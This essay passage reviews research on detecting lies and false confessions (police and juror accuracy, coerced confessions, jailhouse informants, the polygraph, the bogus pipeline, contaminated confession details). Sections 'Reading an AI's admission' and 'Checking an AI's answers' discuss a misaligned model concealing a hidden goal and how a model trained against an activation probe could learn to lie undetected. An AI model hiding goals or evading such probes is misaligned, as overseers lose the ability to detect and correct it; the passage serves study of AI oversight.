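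Two studies tested police officers on statements from real criminal cases. In one, officers watched press conferences at which people appealed for help in finding missing relatives whom they had killed. The officers did no better than chance. In the other, officers who watched real police interviews did distinguish lies from truths, but they judged individual statements, not whether the suspect was guilty. The researchers did not show the same interviews to members of the public, so the officers may have succeeded because these statements were easier to judge.

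Professional experience makes little difference to accuracy. Bond and DePaulo collected 20 comparisons in which professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as people without relevant experience, and the professionals were no more accurate. Across the wider literature, professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, while others called 56% true.

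A few people may still be unusually good at detecting lies. Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported in 1991 that US Secret Service agents were right 64% of the time. Science News' *Lie defectives* quotes O'Sullivan as saying that individuals differ significantly "if you pick your subjects appropriately", for example by testing police officers on lies about crime. But *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites critics who have dismissed the high scores as a statistical fluke.

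Chance alone can produce impressive scores on a short test. If 1,000 people guess at random whether each of ten statements is true, about 55 of them will get eight or more right. A researcher would have to test those 55 again on new statements to find out whether any of them can tell true statements from false ones.

The experiments leave out the information people use most to detect lies in ordinary life. When asked how they discovered a lie, people seldom mention the liar's behaviour. They usually say it took days, weeks or months, and that they learned the truth from physical evidence or from someone else. The 54% figure is therefore a good guide to how well a listener can tell lies from truth on the spot, but not to how often liars eventually get caught.

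### Students and police judge the same confessions

Most research on lie detection uses denials, opinions or accounts of events. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions. They recorded inmates of a Massachusetts prison confessing to the crimes they were serving time for. Each man also made up a confession to another inmate's crime after hearing a one- or two-sentence description of it. An interviewer asked the same ten follow-up questions each time, such as whether anyone had seen him do it.

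The researchers then put together a tape of ten men confessing to crimes that included armed robbery and burglary. Five of the confessions were true and five were false. They played the tape to 61 students and 57 police investigators with an average of 11 years' experience. Some participants watched the video and others heard only the sound. After each confession, participants decided whether the man was guilty and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

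The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for each group's belief, which is the share of true confessions the group believed divided by the share of false confessions it believed.

| Judges | Correct | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Average confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, sound only | 64% | 70% | 42% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Students, video | 53% | 56% | 50% | 6.2 | 1.1 |
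| Police, sound only | 55% | 70% | 61% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Police, video | 42% | 58% | 74% | 7.7 | 0.8 |

Overall, the students were right 59% of the time and the police investigators 48%, yet the investigators were more confident. The more experienced investigators tended to be less accurate.

The ratio of 0.8 means that when investigators watching the video believed a confession, it was slightly more likely to be false. This figure deserves little weight, because there were only five false confessions and one or two convincing ones could have produced it. The investigators' 42% accuracy was also not reliably worse than guessing.

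Earlier studies had found that police tend to disbelieve suspects who deny a crime, which suggested that they generally suspect people of lying. In this study, however, they erred by believing false confessions. They seem to have been quick to presume guilt, which makes denials look false and confessions look true.

Investigators' tendency to believe confessions may be reasonable in their normal work, since probably far fewer than half of the confessions they hear are false. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they told another 20 investigators and 21 students that exactly half of the videotaped confessions were true. This removed the investigators' bias, and the share of false confessions they believed fell to 53%. But neither group could tell true confessions from false ones. The investigators were right 48.5% of the time and the students 54%, a difference that could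 easily be chance. The investigators were still more confident than the students, at 7.0 against 5.7.

Prison inmates may be unusually good liars, and these men had nothing to lose if nobody believed them. Both points could help explain the low scores, but not why students did better than police on the same recordings. False confessions in real cases might well be harder to spot, because the inmates invented theirs in a few minutes, while an innocent suspect may go over a story for hours with detectives who know the facts.

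### Confessions that jurors know came from pressure

Jurors often learn how the police obtained a confession, which should help them more than the defendant's manner does. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to uphold a conviction after the trial judge had wrongly admitted a coerced confession, if the mistake was a "harmless error". Appeal courts therefore have to judge whether the confession affected the verdict.

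Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, examined that effect with 85 psychology students acting as jurors. The students read versions of a murder trial transcript in which the defendant had confessed after a high-pressure interrogation, had confessed after a low-pressure one, or had not confessed. In the versions with a confession, the judge either admitted it or ruled it inadmissible.

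A confession made the students more likely to convict, even when they thought the police had coerced it, when the judge had struck it from the record and when they said it had not influenced them. Their other answers seemed to follow what the law asks. They rated the high-pressure confession as less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling correctly and reported that the confession had influenced them less.

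The students acting as jurors may have been reasonable to give a pressured confession a little weight, although the judge had forbidden it in some versions. In the cheating experiment described earlier, guilty students were still twice as likely as innocent ones to confess when faced with both minimization and a deal. More troubling, the students acting as jurors could not tell how much the confession had affected them, and people who believe they have already disregarded evidence have no reason to correct for it.

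Psychologists attribute the failure partly to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character or wishes and to underestimate the effect of their situation. *Just as I Expected* points out that jurors also share the common belief that people don't act against their own interests. Together, the error and the belief lead jurors to conclude that a man who confessed to murder did so because he was guilty.

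The belief that people don't make false statements against their own interest is a good rule in many situations, and it is why a confession counts for more than a boast. It can fail in an interrogation, where the suspect may care more about immediate relief than about a later sentence, but a juror in court thinks about the sentence rather than the immediate relief.

According to The Jury Expert, people tend to accept that others might confess falsely under duress, but most think they never would themselves. A juror who applies that standard to the defendant will see the confession as strong evidence of guilt.

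Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* describes research in which people saw a high-pressure interrogation as less coercive when other evidence supported the confession, even though that evidence did not change what the police had done. The evidence may have made the suspect look guilty, and so made the pressure look justified.

Even DNA evidence doesn't always outweigh a confession. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes experiments in which DNA evidence suggested that a defendant who had confessed was innocent. Participants generally sided with the DNA, but they voted guilty more often when the prosecution offered a theory to explain the contradiction, for example that the defendant had taken part in a rape but had not ejaculated.

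Real juries have often believed false confessions too. Richard Leo and Richard Ofshe studied 60 cases of proven or probable false confession and found that juries or judges had convicted 73% of the defendants who went to trial. That figure is probably too high, because wrongful convictions attract more attention than acquittals.

### Testimony that jurors know came with a reward

Jurors should find it easier to discount testimony given for a reward than a confession given under interrogation. A shorter sentence is an obvious reason to lie, and jurors don't have to imagine themselves under pressure to understand it. Bond and DePaulo mention research in which jurors gave less weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had received a fee.

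Research on jailhouse informants has produced conflicting results. In an influential 2008 study by Jeffrey Neuschatz and others, telling mock jurors about an informant's incentive did not change their verdicts. *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony*, a later dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, reached a different conclusion with 886 online participants. They watched video testimony in which the informant reported one of four arrangements:

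- no reward
- a vague hope of leniency
- one year off a 20-year sentence
- ten years off a 20-year sentence

A fifth group saw the case without an informant. Participants who learned of an incentive found the informant less credible and were less likely to convict than those who saw the same informant with no incentive. A vague hope of leniency had about the same effect as the one-year reduction, so jurors who hear about a reward may take it into account even if nobody explicitly promised it.

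The size of the reward made no significant difference. But if the five groups were equal in size, each had about 177 people, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Jurors may therefore have reacted slightly to the larger reward in a way that the study missed.

Ignoring the size of an informant's reward isn't necessarily a mistake. An informant who is very unlikely to be punished for perjury gains by lying even if it takes only one year off his sentence. A larger reward would tempt more informants to lie only if some of them thought one year was not worth the trouble or the risk.

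Street (2023), in a master's thesis supervised by Neuschatz, varied the type of incentive given to an informant. Some mock jurors heard from an informant who had received a legal incentive, an illegal one or none, while others heard from no informant. The type of incentive did not affect verdicts in either of the two experiments, and it affected jurors' opinions of the informant only in the second. Street suggests that jurors may assume the prosecution has vouched for a witness by calling him.

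In both Street's second experiment and Kassin and Sukel's work on coerced confessions, people noticed a reason to distrust a statement but did not fully act on it in their verdicts. The Irvine study, which deserves more weight because of its size, shows that people sometimes do. It found that they convicted less often, but that does not show that they discounted the testimony by the right amount. Nobody can say what the right amount is for a fictional informant, since he has no real record of lying.

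### Instructions, experts and deliberation

The weakest safeguard courts use to help jurors with such evidence seems to be an instruction to ignore something they have already heard. Such an instruction failed in Kassin and Sukel's study even though the students remembered the judge's ruling, so forgetting or misunderstanding it does not explain the failure. Keeping the confession from them would have been more effective.

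Telling people how often confessions are false can change how readily they believe a confession, as it did with the police investigators, but it also makes them more doubtful of true confessions. The share of true confessions the investigators believed fell from 58% to 50%, although this drop was too small to be statistically reliable.

An expert witness can explain to jurors why innocent people confess. Saying only that it happens may not help much, because potential jurors already accept this, according to Palo Alto University. Jurors who believe they would never confess falsely need to hear how a particular tactic affects ordinary people. For example, an expert could tell them how much minimization and a deal raised the rate of false confessions in the cheating experiment. Jurors could then apply this to the interrogation in their case, though they would still have to decide how closely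 it resembled the experiment.

Deliberation can also change jurors' minds. In *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation* (2022), Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues had 291 students hear a summary of a fictional murder trial and then discuss it in juries of five or six. Depending on the version, a jailhouse informant testified with an incentive, testified without one or did not appear. Juries that heard an informant convicted more often than those that did not.

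During the discussions, jurors who had first favoured conviction were more likely to switch to acquittal. Both sides centred their arguments on the informant's testimony, which those who voted guilty called reliable and those who voted not guilty called unreliable. Deliberation therefore exposed jurors to doubts about him, and having to convince others may also have helped them notice how much the case depended on his word. The case was fictional and had no true answer, so more acquittals don't prove that the juries became more accurate.

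### Reading an AI's admission

Someone who reads an AI's admission usually has only text, which is less of a handicap than it might seem. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who read transcripts of human speech judged honesty more accurately than those who watched silent video, and about as accurately as those who heard the speaker. A reader also isn't misled by the signs of nervousness that make worried people look dishonest.

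A reader who does as well as a listener at detecting lies is still barely better than chance, and an AI model may be harder to judge than a person. People had more difficulty detecting lies that speakers had prepared in advance. A model can compose a long, orderly answer to any question and write a false account as fluently as a true one, so hesitation or clumsiness is unlikely to expose it.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some false admissions. Levine (2014) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and counts a statement made without intent to mislead as honest, even if it is wrong. By that definition, Peter Reilly's false confession was honest, because he had come to believe that he had killed his mother. A model that admits to a hidden goal because an admission fits the conversation may also have no intent to deceive. A reader who correctly senses no deceit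 could then mistakenly conclude that the admission is true.

The tendency to overlook a speaker's situation could easily affect readers of AI admissions too. A model's situation includes its instructions, the earlier messages and the training that made some answers more likely than others. A screenshot of an admission leaves out most of this. Paul Heaton's ChatGPT statement looks much more like a confession when readers don't see the negotiation that produced it.

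Readers need to see the whole conversation, but Kassin and Sukel's results suggest that this won't be enough. Readers may agree that a question was leading and still let the answer influence them. Comparing the answer with the kind of baseline described earlier doesn't depend on their ability to allow for the leading question.

The belief that nobody confesses against their own interest is especially likely to mislead people about AI. People who hold it find human confessions credible because an innocent person would have a great deal to lose by confessing. An AI model that admits to a hidden goal may risk being retrained, but this is a similar sacrifice only if the model cares about being retrained. If the developer has offered a reward for admissions, confessing may even serve the model's interests.

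A well-behaved model might lose the least by admitting that it could be misaligned. Developers generally want a model to accept correction and report possible faults. A model that had learned this thoroughly could say that it might be misaligned whenever it was unsure, because an unnecessary investigation would not interfere with its goals. A misaligned model trying to preserve its goals would have a strong reason to stay silent. The usual assumption about confessions would then be backwards, because the harmless model would have less reason than the dangerous one to avoid an admission.

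In the earlier calculations, an admission was about 76% likely to be true if 1% of aligned models falsely accused themselves, but only about 14% likely if 20% did. A reader who assumes the rate is 1% when it is 20% will trust admissions far too much.

Readers could also make the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a machine that will say anything may dismiss a true admission without asking what prompted it. The research on juries can't show which mistake is more common with chatbots, because the jurors were judging people and assumed they had human motives.

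It also matters who judges an admission. In a handful of experiments, people rated a speaker as more truthful when they talked to the speaker themselves than when they watched someone else do so. A researcher who has spent hours questioning a model may therefore not be the best person to decide whether it is sincere. A specialist in finding misaligned models could also resemble the police investigators, who were confident and too ready to believe a confession.

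A developer could test its reviewers before relying on them. It would collect true admissions from model organisms, which are trained to have a known flaw, and matching false admissions from models without that flaw. Reviewers would judge each admission and state their confidence, as the students and police did. Some would see only the admission, while others would also see the full conversation or the reward on offer. Comparing these groups would show whether the extra information improved reviewers' judgement or only made them more suspicious. The test would need more than ten items. With 40 transcripts, half of them true admissions, a reviewer who guessed every time would have about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more right.

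## The polygraph and the pretended lie detector

People judge honesty poorly, so police forces and governments have long wanted an instrument to do it for them. The best known is the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan authorised all US federal agencies to use it, according to *A Review of The Polygraph*. By 2003 most US police departments were testing job applicants with it, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, published that year. The council advises the US government on science, and its report is still the main reference on the test's accuracy.

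A polygraph doesn't record anything specific to lying. Its readings change when someone is aroused, for example by fear, anger or mental effort. An innocent suspect may fear being disbelieved as much as a guilty one fears exposure. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can show the reactions expected of liars if others already think they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group. An innocent person whom detectives have been accusing for hours could easily fail the test for this reason.

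### Reacting to an accusation or recognising a detail

Some people react strongly to every question, so an examiner can't treat each strong reaction as a lie. Faunce (2018) says the classical polygraph relies on the comparison-question test, which compares a person's reactions to two sorts of question. One is an accusation, such as "Did you stab your neighbour?" The other is a vague question about past misconduct, such as "Have you ever hurt someone who trusted you?" The examiner expects nearly everyone to answer no to the vague question and feel uneasy about it. In theory, an innocent person will worry more about the vague question and a guilty person more about the accusation. But an innocent person suspected of murder has an obvious reason to react most to the question about the murder.

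In a concealed-information test, the examiner looks for signs that a person recognises details of the crime. The examiner might ask whether the killer used a rope, a knife, a hammer, a pistol or a scarf, and see whether the suspect reacts most to the true answer. An innocent person may be frightened, but has no reason to react more to the true answer than to the others.

This makes the rate of false alarms easy to estimate. Suppose there are six questions, each with five equally plausible answers. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most to the true answer on any question, and the chance of doing so on at least four of the six is

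15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%. Nobody can do the same calculation for the comparison-question test, because nobody knows how often innocent people find an accusation more upsetting than a vague question.

The calculation no longer holds if the details have leaked, since an innocent suspect who read about the hammer in a newspaper may react to it too. Leaks may not ruin the test completely. Perillo and Kassin, who ran the bluffing experiments described earlier, cite a 2010 study by Zvi and others in which innocent people who knew the details still reacted less than mock criminals did. The test also requires a known crime to ask about, so examiners can't use it for routine checks on employees.

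### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, most of which used staged crimes. The median accuracy index across 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The council concluded that a test about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the person hasn't learned how to beat it.

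The polygraph detects lies considerably better than people do by listening. The review article *Lie Detection* also finds that physiological methods are more accurate than watching someone's manner, but still well below the accuracy a criminal conviction requires.

Accuracy is almost certainly lower outside the laboratory. A volunteer who has committed a staged theft has little to fear from failing, and laboratory conditions vary much less than those in police work. In real cases, as with confessions, researchers seldom know for certain who was lying, and the test itself can affect the outcome.

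Confessions are a particularly misleading way to establish who was lying when researchers measure the polygraph's accuracy. Suppose the polygraph were no better than tossing a coin, and police tested 100 guilty suspects. About 50 would fail. If police interrogated only those 50 and 20 confessed, researchers would have 20 confirmed liars, all of whom had failed the test, so the polygraph would appear to catch every liar. An innocent suspect who failed and then confessed falsely would also count as a success.

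Most of the evidence also concerns questions about particular events, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Security screening relies on broader questions. An employee asked whether he ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether a remark to a colleague counts, so he may believe he is lying when his answer is true.

Supporters of the comparison-question test have since claimed that it is at least 90% accurate. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) examined the research published after the council's review, including a new method of estimating accuracy, and rejected the claim. It concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's findings were still valid, among them that the test's error rate is unknown.

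### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test works badly when very few people are guilty. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve. The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to avoid accusing loyal employees. The last two rows of the table follow from the council's figures.

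| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the first setting, investigators have to look into about 200 loyal employees for every spy they catch. The second setting flags very few loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the test at that setting is weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

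Someone who failed the same test would be much more likely to be a spy in a group with more spies. If 5% of the employees were spies, the same as the share of misaligned models in the earlier examples, someone who failed would have a 21% chance of being a spy at the first setting and a 73% chance at the second.

Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who get a positive result. The council pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It recommended that agencies treat a failed test as, at most, a reason to investigate further. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories prompted the review, later narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Screening fewer people reduces the number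 of false alarms but doesn't make the test more accurate.

### Beating the test

A guilty person can beat a comparison-question test by reacting more strongly to the vague comparison questions, so that the reaction to the accusation no longer stands out. In a 1994 experiment, Honts, Raskin and Kircher taught people who had committed a mock crime to do this by biting their tongues, pressing their toes to the floor or counting backwards by sevens. About half of them beat the test, and their tricks were hard to detect.

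If half of the eight spies who failed at the first setting had learned these tricks well enough to pass, the test would catch only four of the ten spies. It would still flag about 1,600 loyal employees, because they would have had no reason to learn the tricks. The likelihood ratio of a failed test would drop from 5 to 2.5. A foreign intelligence service has reason to train its agents to pass and the resources to do it, so the test could be least accurate for the people it is most important to catch.

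Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. By his own account, his Soviet contacts simply advised him to sleep well, relax and be friendly to the examiner.

Ames's case illustrates the council's warning that too much faith in the polygraph can lead agencies to neglect other precautions. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, which was stronger evidence about him than either polygraph test. One spy's passing can't show how often spies pass, and even the more sensitive setting in the council's example would miss a fifth of them.

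### A machine that seems to read attitudes

The council thought the polygraph might still deter wrongdoing and encourage people to admit it. Those benefits come from people's belief that the test works, so a convincing fake might produce them too.

Psychologists had been using such a fake for decades. Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, describe a sham machine that supposedly measures what people really feel. They retell an old story about a prince who told suspects that a donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail, then sent them blindfolded into a room to pull it. The prince had covered the tail with black powder, and he accused the one man who came out with clean hands.

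One version of the machine worked as follows:

1. The subject filled in a short questionnaire about harmless matters such as films and music, and an accomplice secretly copied the answers.
2. The experimenter attached electrodes to the subject's forearms and said that the machine could detect tiny muscle movements that revealed a person's first, undistorted reaction.
3. He read out the same questions, while the accomplice moved the needle from another room to match the copied answers. The subject could try to fool the machine on one question, and it still gave the right answer.
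4. He then hid the dial and asked the subject to predict its reading on new, more sensitive questions.

In one experiment, 60 white men rated how well various traits described either "Americans" or "Negroes" (the researchers' word). Half predicted the machine's readings and half used an ordinary rating scale. The scale ran from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic).

| Trait and group | Ordinary rating | Predicted reading |
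|---|---|---|
| Honest, Americans | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Honest, Black people | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy, Americans | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy, Black people | −0.73 | 0.60 |

The men who believed that the machine could expose them expressed much more prejudice than the men who answered on an ordinary scale. Jones and Sigall did not assume that the second group had hidden their views, though that is the natural explanation. A man unsure of his own feelings might find it less embarrassing to predict prejudice and turn out to be tolerant than the reverse. He might also assume that everyone has some buried prejudice, and guess that the machine would find his. In either case, his answer would be less flattering but no more accurate. Jones and Sigall also acknowledged that the result might have been different if they had asked the second group to be completely candid.

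Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline reliably made people give fewer socially desirable answers. They considered this reasonable evidence that it makes people more truthful. The effect was larger when subjects had to guess the machine's output, which could mean that guessing encourages either candour or hedging.

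The case that a sham test makes people more truthful is stronger when they report their behaviour. In *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking*, Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley found that more people said they smoked frequently when they faced such a test. Smokers know whether they smoke, so they have much less need to guess what a machine will find.

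Wearing electrodes might affect people's answers. *Unraveling honest responding* describes a later study in which Ward and King controlled for this by attaching sensors to everyone's cheek and wrist. They told one group that the sensors measured muscle activity and the other that the sensors detected deception, so any difference between the groups' answers would come from what people believed about the sensors.

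### Confessing because a check will follow

The threat of a check can also make people less truthful. Perillo and Kassin (2011) tested a bluff in which an interrogator says that evidence exists but nobody has examined it yet. This is milder than the false-evidence ploy because the interrogator doesn't claim that the evidence proves guilt.

Their first two experiments used the computer crash described earlier, in which no student had pressed the forbidden key. The experimenter told some students that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, but only her professor had the password. The third experiment used a version of the cheating experiment, with a hidden camera whose recording a technician would open hours later.

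| Experiment | Students | Confessed without the bluff | Confessed with the bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer crash | Innocent | 27% | 87% |
| Second computer crash | Innocent | 47% | 74% |
| Cheating | Innocent | 0% | 50% |
| Cheating | Guilty | 87% | 93% |

In the cheating experiment, the bluff barely changed how often guilty students confessed, because nearly all of them confessed without it. With the bluff, a guilty student was only 1.86 times as likely to confess as an innocent one. Without it, the ratio was much higher but cannot be estimated precisely, because none of the about 14 innocent students confessed. If one had, the ratio would have been about 12.

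In the second experiment, three-quarters of the students who confessed after the bluff gave it as a reason. These students expected the record to clear them, and nobody came to believe they had pressed the key. In the cheating experiment, 75% of the innocent students who refused to sign after the bluff also mentioned the bluff, so the promise of a later check can also give an innocent person the confidence to refuse to confess.

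John E. Reid and Associates objects in its *Research Review* that no authority on interrogation recommends what Perillo and Kassin did. The firm sells training in the Reid technique, but it has a point about the cheating experiment. The experimenter told students who refused to sign that they "obviously" wouldn't get in trouble if the recording cleared them, and a real detective might not be so reassuring. But the description of the computer-crash experiments mentions no such promise, and the bluff increased false confessions in those too. The groups were small and another experiment found no effect, so it is uncertain how much the bluff raises the risk of a false confession.

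Police questioned Todd Johnson, a Missouri man, for 19 hours about the killing of his wife. He confessed when they said they would send blood from his car for DNA testing, which he expected to clear him because he knew the blood could not be hers. A court later acquitted him. Jeffrey Deskovic also expected DNA to clear him. The DNA did not match his, but the jury convicted him.

Suspects who hear that they have already failed a test can't hope that it will clear them, and they may start to doubt themselves, as Peter Reilly did. Police used a similar ploy on Michael Crowe, telling him he had failed a voice stress test, which supposedly detects lies from changes in the voice.

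The sham machine and the bluff probably had different effects because only the bluff made a false admission seem less risky. Jones and Sigall's subjects expected the machine to contradict any wrong answer, and nobody pressed them to give an unflattering one. Perillo and Kassin's students were pressed to sign a confession and thought the recording would undo the harm if they confessed falsely.

### Checking an AI's answers

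A developer might want to check a model's denial or admission with an activation probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal numerical states whether it is lying. Researchers can easily test a probe on models they have told to state falsehoods, such as that Paris is in Italy, which is the equivalent of a staged crime. But a model hiding a goal of its own may be in quite a different state from one lying on request, so the test also needs models that conceal something without being told to. Researchers should use what they know about how they trained these models to establish what each one is hiding. Relying on the models' admissions could make a useless probe look good, as confessions did for the coin.

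A probe could also share the polygraph's basic fault of responding to something that often accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. An honest model might set it off just by answering a question about deception. At the false-alarm rate of the council's more sensitive setting, a probe that checked a million honest answers would flag about 160,000 of them.

People have to learn how to beat a polygraph, but a developer could accidentally teach a model to beat a probe. If training penalises the model whenever the probe detects a lie, it rewards any change that stops the probe from reacting. The model might become more honest, or it might go on lying in ways the probe misses. The developer can guard against this by using a second probe only for checks, not for training, although lies that both probes miss would still go undetected.

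Telling a model about a probe may change its answers even if the probe is useless. An aligned model that can't rule out a hidden goal might admit to one because it would rather make a false admission than a denial that the probe contradicts. Jones and Sigall's subjects may have hedged in the same way. The model might also admit to a hidden goal because it expects the probe to clear it later, like the students who signed confessions after the bluff.

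Researchers could measure the probe's accuracy separately from the effect of believing in it. They would run a working probe on model organisms with a known hidden goal and on versions without one, and tell only half of each group about the probe. In the half that was not told, they would compare the probe's readings with the known goals to measure its accuracy. They would then compare the two halves' answers to see whether belief in the probe led to more true admissions, more false ones or both.

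A developer could also pretend to have a probe, but the pretence would work only while the model believed it. Jones and Sigall convinced people that a fake lie detector worked by making its needle repeat answers those people had given minutes before. Some subjects in later studies insisted that the machine worked even after researchers explained the trick. A model may be harder to convince, because its training data could include research on how well real probes work and accounts of earlier bluffs. Bluffing may also lead models to doubt the developer's genuine offers. A developer with a working probe doesn't need to bluff, since it can take the reading without telling the model anything.

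## Inside knowledge and independent corroboration

Detectives have long tested a confession by checking whether it contains true details that only the guilty person could know. The polygraph's concealed-information test uses the same idea, but in a confession the suspect has to supply the details in words.

The Reid manual recommends keeping some facts about a crime secret and letting the suspect volunteer them. According to the manual, a confession is even stronger if it leads to evidence the police did not have, such as a hidden weapon, because they can't have told the suspect something they didn't know. By the Texas attorney general's account, none of Henry Lee Lucas's confessions led police to an undiscovered body.

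### How innocent people come to know the details

*The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) examined the cases of 40 people who had confessed to rapes or murders and whom DNA later cleared. In 36 of the 38 cases for which Garrett obtained court records, the police reported that the suspect had given specific details of how the crime happened, often details they had never made public. *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) added 26 newer cases and found the same pattern in 62 of the combined 66.

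Since these people were innocent, the details must have come from somewhere else. A few could have been lucky guesses or local gossip, but the police probably disclosed most of them, which is called contamination. In 27 of the first 38 cases, officers denied under oath that they had disclosed anything. Garrett does not accuse them of lying, because after hours of questioning an officer may not remember who mentioned a fact first.

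The figure of 62 out of 66 does not describe false confessions in general, because a confession without details is less likely to persuade a prosecutor or a jury, and so less likely to lead to a wrongful conviction that DNA can later overturn. But it does show that accurate details do not guarantee guilt in the cases that reach court.

A partial recording of David Vasquez's interrogation shows how a detail can pass from detective to suspect. The killer had tied up a woman with cord from her venetian blinds. When asked what he had used, Vasquez suggested ropes, then his belt. A detective told him to think about the sunroom, and he suggested a clothesline. The detective then asked whether he remembered cutting the blind cords, and Vasquez replied, "Ah, it's the same as rope?" When he then said he had stabbed her, the detective shouted that Vasquez had hanged her, and he answered, "Okay, so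 I hung her."

Marcellius Bradford, a teenager in Chicago, said that a friend had hit the victim with a brick, but the police had found a bloodstained piece of concrete. A prosecutor asked him whether the brick was "a piece of concrete from the ground", and he said yes. Someone then crossed out "brick" throughout his typed statement and wrote "concrete". At his friend's trial, Bradford said "brick" again and the prosecutor corrected him. She or a colleague then told the jury that his account fitted the evidence.

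A mistake in a confession sometimes reveals where its details came from. Earl Washington, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, came within nine days of execution in Virginia for a rape and murder. According to his statement, he had taken off the victim's halter top, but the police inventory listed a sundress and no halter top. An early police report contained the same error, which Washington could hardly have made independently. The jury, however, heard mainly about a shirt with a patch missing from its pocket, which he had supposedly left at the scene. Years later, one of the investigators admitted that he or his colleague must have mentioned the shirt first.

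Washington also told the police that the victim was black, when she was white. Garrett found that at least 28 of the 38 suspects had said things that contradicted the known facts. Robert Miller, who was 28, described an 83-year-old woman as only a little older than himself. The prosecutor conceded that Miller had thrown in "a lot of garbage" but asked how he could have known the rest. A fair test of a suspect's inside knowledge would count the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

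Even evidence found through a confession can mislead. Jeffrey Deskovic, the teenager who expected DNA to clear him, reportedly said that he had hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. Police testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. This looked like independent corroboration, but it depended on the officers' word that they had not already known about the cap. A cap is also weaker evidence than the bottle itself, because bottle caps are common litter.

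### What a possible leak does to the evidence

A small chance of contamination can destroy most of a detail's value. Suppose a guilty suspect would supply a secret detail with probability h, and an innocent one would guess it with probability g. If there is a probability q that the questioner has revealed it, and anyone who has heard it repeats it, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is

[q + (1 − q) × h] / [q + (1 − q) × g]

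Suppose a true confession has an 80% chance of including a particular correct detail, and a false one has a 2% chance of including it by guesswork. If the detail could not have leaked, a true confession is 40 times as likely as a false one to include it. A 10% chance that the false confessor learned the detail from a leak reduces that ratio to about 7.

More details don't solve the problem if they could all have leaked together. Three independent details would give a ratio of 64,000 without a leak, but only about 5.6 with a 10% chance that the questioner revealed all three. However long the list, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of a leak, which is 10 in this example. Douglas Warney's confession to a murder in New York State mentioned the victim's nightshirt and ring, the chicken the victim was cooking, and the serrated knife. The prosecutor treated each detail as further proof,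 but one officer could have revealed them all, and DNA later pointed to another man.

### How a confession changes the other evidence

Witness accounts and forensic tests are an independent check on a confession only if the confession has not influenced them. Kassin and colleagues report an analysis of DNA exonerations in which 78% of the cases with a false confession also contained other faulty evidence, such as bad forensic science or a mistaken eyewitness, a significantly higher share than in the other cases. In cases with several errors, the confession had usually come first.

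That order suggests that the confession caused some of the later errors, but police might also rely on both confessions and poor forensic work when a case is weak. Experiments provide better evidence. In a 2016 study by Marion and others, participants were with a woman, secretly working for the researchers, when someone supposedly stole money from a nearby office, so they could give her an alibi. When they heard that she had denied the theft, 95% continued to vouch for her, compared with 45% when they heard that she had admitted it but refused to sign a confession.

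The participants had learned nothing new about where she was. In a real investigation, more than half of the people who could have cleared her would have withdrawn their support, and the police might have taken this as further evidence against her. In New York, John Kogut's alibi witnesses confirmed where he had been on the night of a murder, then withdrew their support after hearing that he had confessed.

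Outside information can also bias experts. In an experiment by Dror and Charlton, five fingerprint examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had judged correctly in earlier cases. Misleading information about the suspect, such as a claim that he was in custody, led them to change 17% of those judgments. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but other studies have found that a reported confession affects how people judge handwriting and how professional examiners read polygraph charts.

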